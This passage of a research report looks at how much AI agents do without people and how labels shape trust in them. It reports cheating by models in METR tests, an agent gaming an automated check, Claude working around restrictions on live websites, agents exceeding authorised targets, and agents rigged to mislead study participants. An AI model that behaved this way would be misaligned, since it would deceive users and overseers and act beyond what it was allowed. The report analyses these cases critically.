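Cheating can make a far bigger difference. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it counted cheating runs as failures and estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (margin of error 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to over 270 hours (METR (2026)). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model did this by itself, so the cheating runs are evidence of operational autonomy, but a customer would not have received the work they asked for. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve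 METR's post about the test, though they evidently allowed this result to be published.

### The same agents at work

OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without human intervention, which is close to the definition of operational autonomy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results:

| Time a person would need | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
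|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. If the geometric midpoint of each band (about 2.8 hours for the first and about 5.7 hours for the second) is taken as its task length, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours for October, compared with about a working week in METR's tests. The 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

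According to Faisal, the investor and writer Ramez Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating from METR's results for comparable models gives 80% horizons 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Work at a company is often vaguely specified and depends on things colleagues already know, whereas METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer could do them. Another part may come from how OpenAI counts. In Anthropic's data, people sometimes intervene because they have changed their minds, so the agent would not necessarily have failed a task in which someone intervened. Naam's ratios are therefore a better guide to how people and agents work together now than to what the agents could do alone.

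A single average also hides large differences between jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It added that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. "Intern" is a more modest title than "engineer", and OpenAI's definition is specific enough to test.

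The research group Epoch AI tried six current models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is a problem for companies that sell "digital employees", but it doesn't show that the agents needed help to finish, because an agent can complete a report by itself that a manager would still send back.

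### The work that remains for people

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes some of the human work that a log of an agent's running time leaves out. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks by acceptable methods. They divide supervision into steering an agent before it runs, monitoring it during the run, and auditing what it did afterwards.

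The clearest case for auditing an agent's work came from a test on fruit fly data. The scientists had filmed flies while a small light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic test. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its numbers. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A less typical fly would have produced a wrong answer.

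Monitoring also required expertise. In another task, the agent had to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposition when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. But the graph could look normal even if every label was off by one video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. A person who only confirmed that the code had run without errors would miss this error.

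When steering the agent, the scientists had to consider how much of the job a person should do in advance. They compared brief prompts, which gave the goal and the data, with long ones that also spelled out intermediate steps. The supervisor worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that credit for the agent's success would belong to whoever wrote the prompt. An agent in a successful demonstration could likewise seem more autonomous than it is because someone prepared the request well.

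Suppose an analysis would take a scientist four hours. An agent does it in 20 minutes, but the scientist spends 40 minutes writing the instructions and 90 minutes checking the method. The log shows a 20-minute run with no human involvement, but the scientist has worked for 130 minutes, so the agent has saved a little under half of the scientist's time.

Checking can be even more burdensome when several agents work together. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a 7,230-word log. They argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts but not the understanding to use them well, which risks making users moral crumple zones. They also note that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes.

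Their fieldwork shows what kinds of work remain, but not how much remains in a typical workplace. The laboratory's team was evaluating agents, so it looked for faults more thoroughly than most users would. Passi and Singh's claim that human oversight "will always be necessary" also goes beyond their evidence. Once the scientists knew about the shortcut with the single fly, they could have written a test that checked for an average from every fly. A person would have had to think of the test, but a computer could then have applied it to each new run.

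### A proof that a computer could check

Mathematics is an unusually good test of how much AI agents do without people. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its agents had written in 11 days. The theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s using large areas of modern mathematics. In a computer-checked proof, every step must be written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before.

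Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof under the direction of one researcher. One person could not have written or closely read everything that dozens of agents produced in 11 days, so the agents must have had a great deal of operational autonomy, even with a human directing them.

The proof checker made it safe to give the agents this autonomy. It rejected any incorrect step, and the agent could try again without asking anyone. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses Fermat's Last Theorem, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. The fly task had no such checker for its method.

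In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. This was in one sense a major success for automation, since engineering takes up much of a researcher's time. But a company that advertised the agents as autonomous researchers on this basis would be overstating their reliability. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original researchers may have favoured their own approach, although they also knew the questions best.

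METR's November results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its staff score the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

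The length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it unattended. Agents needed only one person to direct them on a proof that had occupied mathematicians for centuries, because a program could reject their mistakes. But they could not produce an acceptable answer to a much smaller research question when only an expert could judge the answer.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, advertised itself as a place for AI agents to talk to each other while people watched. Posts in which agents seemed to found religions or plot against humanity soon drew worldwide press coverage. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that stores an agent's personality and memory in files that its owner can edit. Lewis (2026) explains in *Autoreflection* that one of these files wakes the agent on a schedule, a feature known in OpenClaw as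 a heartbeat.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the heartbeat to look for human influence. An agent left alone tends to post at regular intervals, and its owner interrupts that rhythm by telling it to post something. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 29, 30, 31 and 30 minutes would score about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 3, 240 and 5 minutes would give about 1.6, which suggests that somebody prompted the agent for a few minutes, left for four hours and came back.

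Li compared the timing with other clues, including the content of the posts and who owned the accounts, and traced the most famous episodes to their source. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and several came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human intervention. When the site reopened after a temporary shutdown, the accounts that showed signs of human influence came back first, as expected if their owners were paying attention.

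The method can misclassify agents in both directions. An owner could write "preach a new religion" in the personality file and then leave the agent alone, and its timing would look autonomous. An agent that replied whenever another agent mentioned it could post irregularly and look human-directed without any human involvement. Li's findings are therefore stronger for the network as a whole than for any one account.

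They also don't show that people controlled every agent on Moltbook. Lewis studied the site's first twelve days, using 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments, and describes three agents whose timing rules out a person typing for them. These agents described their own files and limits, drew conclusions from them and changed how they operated. One subject was the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The question is a practical one for software that starts afresh from its files each time. Li and Lewis can both be right, because the posts that attracted the most attention may not have been typical. People had probably prompted the viral posts that press reports treated as the agents' own ideas.

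### Actions that nobody asked for

People exaggerated the independence of the agents on Moltbook, but agents can also act more independently than anyone intended. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

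Such a report is good evidence of operational autonomy, even if it also serves as marketing, as critics say of other warnings about AI. Nobody had asked for these actions or stopped them in time. A hidden worker is a much less likely explanation here than for Nate's purchases, since Anthropic had no reason to pay someone to embarrass it.

The incidents provide less evidence about how much autonomy agents have. An agent may need only a few unsupervised seconds to submit a form, and doing so doesn't show that it could finish a week's work. The incidents also count against the agents' reliability, since a dependable agent would have stopped at the restriction.

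Training is a simpler explanation for an AI agent's disobedience than a will of its own. If training rewards a model for completing tasks, the model may learn to try another approach whenever one is blocked, and it may treat a rule as just another obstacle. Instructions may matter too. METR believes that both a task's exact wording and the model's own propensities can influence how often the model cheats in its tests.

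The tendency can also change quickly between models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and was launching the newer model, so the result may make GPT-6 Astra look better than it is. But if the difference is even roughly right, a developer can remove most of this behaviour within one generation of models, at least under test conditions.

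This makes the behaviour look more like a product of training than a settled purpose. It doesn't rule out agency, though, because people's behaviour changes with training and instructions too. An agent's writing about itself doesn't settle the question either. Lewis describes an agent called Tom, which Wikipedia had blocked from editing. Tom complained on its blog that it had chosen its articles itself and that editors had then questioned whether it was real enough to have done so. A language model trained on human writing could produce this complaint whether or not it had any reasons of its own. Lewis assumes that no person occupies Tom's perspective and sets the question of consciousness aside.

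The theories of agency therefore lead to different conclusions about the same incident, even with a complete log of what Claude did. By Chan and colleagues' criteria, working around a restriction makes an agent more agentic, because nobody specified how it should reach its goal. Barandiaran and Almendros would reply that the agent had nothing at stake in getting past the restriction.

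## Experiments and surveys on how presentation changes trust and belief

Most people who work with AI agents never see a log of what the agents did. They rely on descriptions from sellers, employers or news stories. Experimenters test how much these descriptions matter by changing the wording while keeping the work or the system the same.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check a document less carefully if they think an "AI employee" wrote it. Emma Wiles teaches at Boston University, and her three co-authors work for the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

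The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About a week after an initial survey, 857 of them came back for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents with planted errors as possible. The human resources managers got job descriptions and the finance managers got budget documents. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the manager had used an AI tool to write the drafts, that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had written them, or that a human employee named Alex had. The documents were the same in each case.

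The label made no significant difference to any main outcome across the whole sample. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors that a manager found with the share of flagged passages that really were errors. The tool group averaged 0.481 and the AI employee group scored 0.003 lower, with a standard error of 0.019, so an average drop of more than about 8% is unlikely.

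The label did matter for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. The table gives the tool group's average, followed by the estimate for the AI employee group:

| Outcome | All managers | Managers at companies with AI agents on their charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 score) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Share of planted errors found | 41% → 41% | 37% → 30% |
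| Asked for a second review when it could cost them money | 46% → 48% | 50% → 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 59% → 58% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

Wiles and colleagues emphasise the 16% fall in the F1 score in this subgroup, where the share of errors found fell by 19%. Most press reports say that managers caught 18% fewer errors, and some omit that this applies only to the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the team, attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, also gives the figure as if it held for everyone, and says the comparison was with a chatbot, though the managers had read about an "AI tool". The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using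 AI at work* (2026), a New York Times article, and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, both explain that the label made little difference overall.

### How firm is the subgroup result?

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, which is a small sample for a result that has attracted so much attention. The label lowered the F1 score by 0.084 more at these companies than at the others, with a standard error of 0.039. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

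The result is also weaker evidence if the researchers did not plan in advance to divide the managers this way, because a team that tries many ways of dividing a sample may well find a significant result by chance. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes and the plan to balance the groups by profession, frequency of reviewing and use of AI. It does not mention company charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. Wiles and colleagues did check whether company size, industry or managers' use of AI could explain the result, and none of these produced the same pattern.

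Companies choose whether to put AI on their charts, so those that do may differ in other ways. They are larger, for example, and the managers who answered for them were more junior. Because the labels were assigned at random, the experiment can show that the label "AI employee" changed how managers at these companies worked, but it can't show that the charts are the reason.

The result is at least plausible. Someone whose company has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as a story invented for the experiment, while someone who already works with one can respond out of habit. Some managers also missed or forgot the label. About 76% of the tool group correctly said afterwards who had written the drafts, compared with about 89% of the AI employee group. If the label has an effect, this inattention probably made it look smaller.

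### Responsibility and second opinions

The researchers asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system. At companies with AI on their charts, the AI employee label led managers to assign themselves about nine fewer points and the AI eight more. These shifts were larger than at other companies, but the difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Even with the label, managers assigned more responsibility to themselves (42 points) than to the AI (27).

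Wiles told The New York Times that managers feel responsible for mistakes made by their human staff and the tools they use, but may see an AI employee's mistakes as a problem for the technology team or the executives who wanted it. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* adds that managers assume their company would not have assigned them a bad one. Only the second explanation implies that managers trust the AI, at least indirectly, because a manager who thinks mistakes are somebody else's problem may trust it very little. The experiment measured responsibility and accuracy but did not test whether the shift in responsibility caused the drop in accuracy.

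Wiles also describes the extra requests for a second review as managers passing the job on, but the payment rules suggest a kinder interpretation. Managers earned money by asking for a second review if they had found less than half of the errors, and lost money by asking if they had found most of them. Managers in the subgroup found only 30% to 37% on average, so asking was often the right decision. Wiles and colleagues' results show that the AI employee label made these managers' requests match their performance more often, so although they checked less well, they seem to have been better at recognising when somebody else should look.

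The label had no significant effect on managers' wish to adopt AI, their worries about their jobs or how much authority they thought AI should have. It did increase the share who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points from a base of 58%. This was one of the few effects that appeared across the whole sample.

### A name, a job title or autonomy?

The experiment does not isolate autonomy. In the version for finance managers, the AI tool has no name, and the manager has only recently started using it. ALEX-3, by contrast, has a human-sounding name, has reported to the manager for six months, appears on the department's chart and works "like your other team members". Any of these details could have changed how carefully managers checked.

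The six months matter most because they give managers a sensible reason to check less. Half a year of working with an assistant without a disaster is some evidence that it is reliable, and a new tool has no such record. A manager who responded to this detail was not necessarily under an illusion.

Readers can't tell from either description how much the system can do without supervision. The wording implies a difference, since the manager "used" the tool in one version and ALEX-3 "has drafted" the documents in the other. But a manager could conclude from either that the software wrote the drafts and a person had to check them. Operational autonomy is about the same in both versions.

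Managers in the human employee group did not check Alex's work less well, which helps to rule out the word "employee" alone as the cause of managers' carelessness. The effect seems to come from combining an employee's role with AI. To find out which part of the role matters, researchers would have to give some managers a named tool and others an unnamed AI employee, and separately vary how much each system does without approval.

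### Names of driver-assistance systems

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about the names of car systems that can steer and control speed but require the driver to keep paying attention. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five system names, chosen at random, without mentioning the carmaker or explaining what the systems did.

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports a survey by IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute, in which 48% of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, including "Traffic Jam Assist" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was 33% or less. With about 800 answers for each name, the margin of error on a 15-point difference is roughly five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due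 to chance. "Autopilot" also had the highest share of drivers who thought each of the other behaviours, such as texting or reading, would be safe. Few drivers thought a nap would be safe, but the figure was 6% for "Autopilot" and 3% for the other names.

Because the survey assigned names at random, it is also an experiment, and it supports the claim that the name affects what drivers say is safe. The word "Autopilot" alone may not explain the effect, since many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's product, and some may have been thinking of news reports or Elon Musk's promises. This would hardly matter in California's case against Tesla, because the buyers had heard the same things, but it makes the result harder to apply to an unfamiliar product with a similar name.

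The results for Cadillac's "Super Cruise" show that names can also lead people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that tracked the driver's eyes instead of warning drivers who took their hands off the wheel, yet no more than a third of drivers thought they could let go. Such a name is safer than one that leads people to overestimate a system, but it may be no more informative.

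*What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring association AAA, reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist to be able to drive a car by themselves. This is a mistake about operational autonomy. But the figure comes without a comparison to a plainer name, so it cannot show how much of the confusion the names caused.

### From opinions to driving

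People's answers in a telephone survey may not predict how they drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment in which 90 participants drove the same vehicle after a short introduction to its driver-assistance system. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received cheerful training about its abilities and convenience. The other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that focused more on its limits and the driver's responsibility.

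The AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the system. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the results, they were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly returned control to them. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 134 metres in that time. Slow responses are much better evidence of danger than survey answers, although 45 people in each group is too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

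The experiment changed the name and the training together, so it cannot show the effect of the name alone. A driver who spends several minutes hearing about a system's limits will probably be more careful whatever the system is called. The result applies to a whole sales presentation, which may be more relevant in practice because companies rarely present a name without a pitch.

After the drive, both groups tended to be more confident, and many of the differences between them persisted or grew. A short drive in which the system mostly works gives people little reason to set the advertising aside, because they see few of the rare failures that would show them the system's limits. Passi and Singh noted a similar problem with reliable AI agents.

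Displays can also confuse drivers. In another experiment that IIHS describes, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and tried to tell from the dashboard what its assistance system was doing. Without training, most had trouble recognising when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. A brief introduction to the icons helped many people recognise this and see that they had to take over, but they often could not explain why it had happened.

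### "AI", "algorithm" and humanlike descriptions

*"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer et al., 2022) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that described decision-making software using different terms, such as "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The terms changed how complex people thought the software was and, in some settings, how much they trusted it.

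Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether humanlike descriptions make people trust a product more. They randomly gave 954 people either humanlike or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. Some humanlike descriptions credited the product with thought and others with agency. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. The type of product seemed to matter more, and responses varied with age.

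This null result is evidence against the idea that removing verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" would be enough to correct the public's trust in AI, but it doesn't rule out other effects. Inie and colleagues asked people which products they would trust, while Wiles and colleagues measured how well people checked a document. A person can say they trust two systems equally and still read one system's output more carefully. The participants in the study by Inie and colleagues also had only a description of each product, whereas an employee may hear a product called a teammate every day for a year.

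### Credit and blame

Descriptions can also change who gets credit. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, and press coverage often treated the software as the artist. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein et al., 2020) found that people who saw the AI as more humanlike also gave it more responsibility for the work. When the researchers then described an AI system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent, the wording changed how humanlike the system seemed and how people divided responsibility among those involved. This matters to human artists and programmers because credit can bring them money and work.

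*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold a person more responsible when something goes wrong if that person was working with AI rather than with another person. It reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a team processing bank loans, made up of either a person and an AI system or two people. Something goes wrong, for example because the team has discriminated against applicants, and nothing in the story shows which team member is at fault.

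Participants held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did not use the AI as an excuse when they imagined themselves as the person in the team. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 47.8 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one, a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). The largest effect, in the second study, was 0.71.

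Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as confined to its instructions and the person as free to question or overrule it. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for the effect, while ratings of whether the AI had a mind did not. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not experimentally vary them, so the explanation is less secure than the main finding. They also did not preregister the studies.

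The result can be reconciled with that of Wiles and colleagues, whose managers sometimes shifted responsibility to the AI, because the two teams made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of an AI. People could blame an AI less than they would blame a person and still blame it more when their company calls it an employee.

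Together the studies suggest a more specific version of Timaite and Castelle's warning that companies may escape blame by presenting products as agents. People tend to think a machine had little choice, so they don't automatically blame it. Marketing that convinces them it acts independently might make them more willing to do so. Testing this would require repeating the loan scenario and varying how autonomous the AI sounds.

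Judgements of cause and blame also depend on who carries out the harmful act. In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which a human gave instructions and an AI did the hacking, or the reverse. When the party doing the hacking had an intermediate amount of agency, participants saw it as more of a cause and blamed it more, whether it was the human or the AI. These cases are closer to the use of an AI agent than the loan scenario is, because an agent visibly deletes the file or sends the payment itself. However, participants' judgements about cause and blame in a story do not decide who should pay for the damage.

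### Changing autonomy without changing the name

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, come closer to isolating autonomy. In four experiments with 2,702 American adults, they described an imaginary assistant, always named Corion, that did calculations and searched for information. In the first experiment, 254 people read either that Corion acted completely independently and could turn itself on at any time, or that it could do neither.

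People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the other group, which only confirms that they had read the description. They also rated its capacity to feel and sense about 30 points higher. The description did not say that Corion could feel anything, so they evidently inferred feelings from its independence. They saw AI in general as somewhat more harmful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but were no more in favour of banning advanced AI.

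In the two later experiments, participants were also told whether Corion had feelings, and the description of its autonomy then had far less influence on whether they thought it could feel. The description accounted for about 30% of the variation in answers in the first experiment (converting the reported effect size) and about 2% in the later ones. This suggests that plainly stating what a system lacks can prevent much of the false inference from autonomy to feelings. However, some participants may have just repeated what they had read, and ChatGPT's release between the earlier and later experiments may have affected the answers.

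Pauketat and colleagues changed both agency and operational autonomy, as this report uses those terms. The autonomous Corion noticed a cool breeze, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind instead. A commercial agent that works all night on an assigned task does nothing like this. Someone might reasonably attribute a mind to a machine that changes its own goals but not to one that only runs for a long time. The experiment therefore shows what people infer from a claim of independent will, which may be more than they infer from a claim that a product "runs unattended".

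Many customers may not notice the distinction anyway. In pilot studies, Pauketat and colleagues asked people what "autonomy" meant. One group of 124 wrote about independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another group of 100 ranked capacities such as free will, self-control and the ability to change one's own goals as central to it. When a company uses "autonomous" only in the engineering sense, some customers will therefore think it is claiming that the product has free will. Customers would be much less likely to misunderstand a phrase such as "works for up to an hour without approval".

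### Noticing when an agent misleads its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check the work of AI agents. They had 303 people use agents for realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs or planning a trip. The agents had been tampered with so that they misled the user, for instance by ranking the candidates unfairly. Each participant did three tasks and then answered a neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

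All participants received some kind of warning. Among those given the weakest, a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. These figures include people who were unsure. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described what had happened.

Detection rates were low even though 75% of participants had said beforehand that they were confident of spotting problems with AI. About 76% said that they often checked its output. In the medical task, which participants considered the most serious, they noticed only 7.3% of the deceptions. Asking users to approve an agent's work is therefore a weak safeguard if they can't easily see what is wrong with it.

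The comparison between warnings is less reliable. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their method, but report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the second set of sizes is right, the difference between 20% and 25% is three people. The evidence is even weaker for their claim that technical experts do worse than other users. With the weakest warning, about five of the 69 experts (6.8%) and about eleven of the 114 others (9.6%) noticed something.

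Every participant worked with agents that misled them, so the study cannot show how many would have reported something odd about an honest agent. No one did the same tasks with a human assistant or ordinary software, and people might miss a well-hidden problem with those too. The study is good evidence that users often fail to notice when an agent misleads them, but it provides no evidence that calling the product an agent makes them less likely to notice.

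Participants who noticed a problem had started with slightly less trust in AI, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale versus 3.96 for the rest. This fits the idea that trust makes people less watchful. Alternatively, some people may be suspicious by temperament, and would have distrusted AI and spotted the problem however the agent was described.

### What the public believes about AI minds

Surveys can show how common a belief is outside the laboratory, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the Sentience Institute's nationally representative AIMS survey of 2023, about one in five American adults said that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, surveyed 300 Americans and found that about two-thirds attributed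 at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the questions were asked. The AIMS survey asked people to choose yes, no or unsure. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale and counted everyone who chose a rating above the lowest in the two-thirds. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that ChatGPT feels anything, but won't rule it out, could answer "no" to AIMS and still be counted in the two-thirds. A headline that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious would therefore be misleading.

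People who used ChatGPT more often attributed a greater capacity for experience to it. Using a chatbot may make it seem more like a person, as Natale's theory of banal deception would suggest. But people who already find chatbots lifelike may also enjoy them more and so use them more often. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment that gave some non-users a chatbot for several months could.

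Among Li and colleagues' participants, those who remembered a bad experience with AI trusted it less, rating their trust at 3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for the others. They also said they checked its output more, but they were nearly as confident as the others in their ability to spot problems. People may learn from bad experiences that AI makes mistakes without learning how to find them.

The public has also become more worried. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the 2021 AIMS survey, 51% of American adults thought AI might harm them personally and 65% thought it might harm future generations. Both shares had risen by 2023, when 48% also agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction.

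Someone can fear what AI will do to society and still trust a particular product enough to accept an agent's flight booking without reading it. Before starting their tasks, 97% of participants in Li and colleagues' study reported at least moderate trust that AI would do a job correctly. The participants were volunteers, and most used AI often, so they do not represent the public.

These polls largely predate the AI agents of 2026, and they ask mainly about minds, feelings and danger. They provide little evidence about whether people think a product can do its job without hidden staff or frequent corrections. Questions about operational autonomy, such as how often an agent needs help, can have right answers, so a survey could show how many people are wrong about them. Surveys can't show this for consciousness, because philosophers still disagree about whether any AI system is conscious.

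Surveys of companies also need careful wording. The finding that 23% of managers work at companies with AI agents on their charts comes from a question about "org and/or work charts". A workflow chart might list an agent beside a database as a step in processing an invoice, so some of the 23% may work at companies that treat the agent as ordinary software. Separately, 31% of managers said their leaders described AI as a teammate or employee, which is better evidence of how companies talk about it. The survey sampled only human resources and finance managers, so neither figure describes companies in general.

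### Connecting the labels to the beliefs

The experiments show that a description can change what people do or say, at least for some tasks and some people. The surveys show that many people hold generous views of AI's mental abilities. Neither shows that companies' marketing produced those views. People may have got them from films, news stories or using the products.

A company with a working agent could help researchers run the kind of test that is also needed for Natale's theory. New customers would all get the same agent but see one of four descriptions, chosen at random. Two would give it a human name and a job title, and two would present it as software. Within each pair, one would just call it autonomous, while the other would state how long it usually runs and how often people step in. The researchers would ask customers how many tasks in 100 they expect the agent to finish without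 help, then compare the answers with its logs. They would also record how carefully customers check its work, and repeat the question after three months.

If the name and job title raised customers' estimates above the true figure, this would be direct evidence that humanlike marketing creates a false belief about operational autonomy. If only the vague word "autonomous" raised them, companies could keep the names and publish the true figures. If customers corrected their estimates after a few weeks of use, the error would matter much less.

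Judging by the spread of scores in Wiles and colleagues' data, such an experiment would need about 1,100 managers from companies with AI on their charts to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of theirs. Their study had about 160 such managers with usable scores.

Even a large experiment with customers would not explain what the wider public believes. To study that, researchers could work with a company that advertises an AI agent in some regions before others, and poll people in all the regions before and after the first advertisements run. If people's estimates of how much the agent does alone rose more where the advertisements ran, the campaign would be the likely cause. The poll would have to ask about that agent by name, since answers to a general question about "AI" would also reflect everything else people had heard in the meantime.
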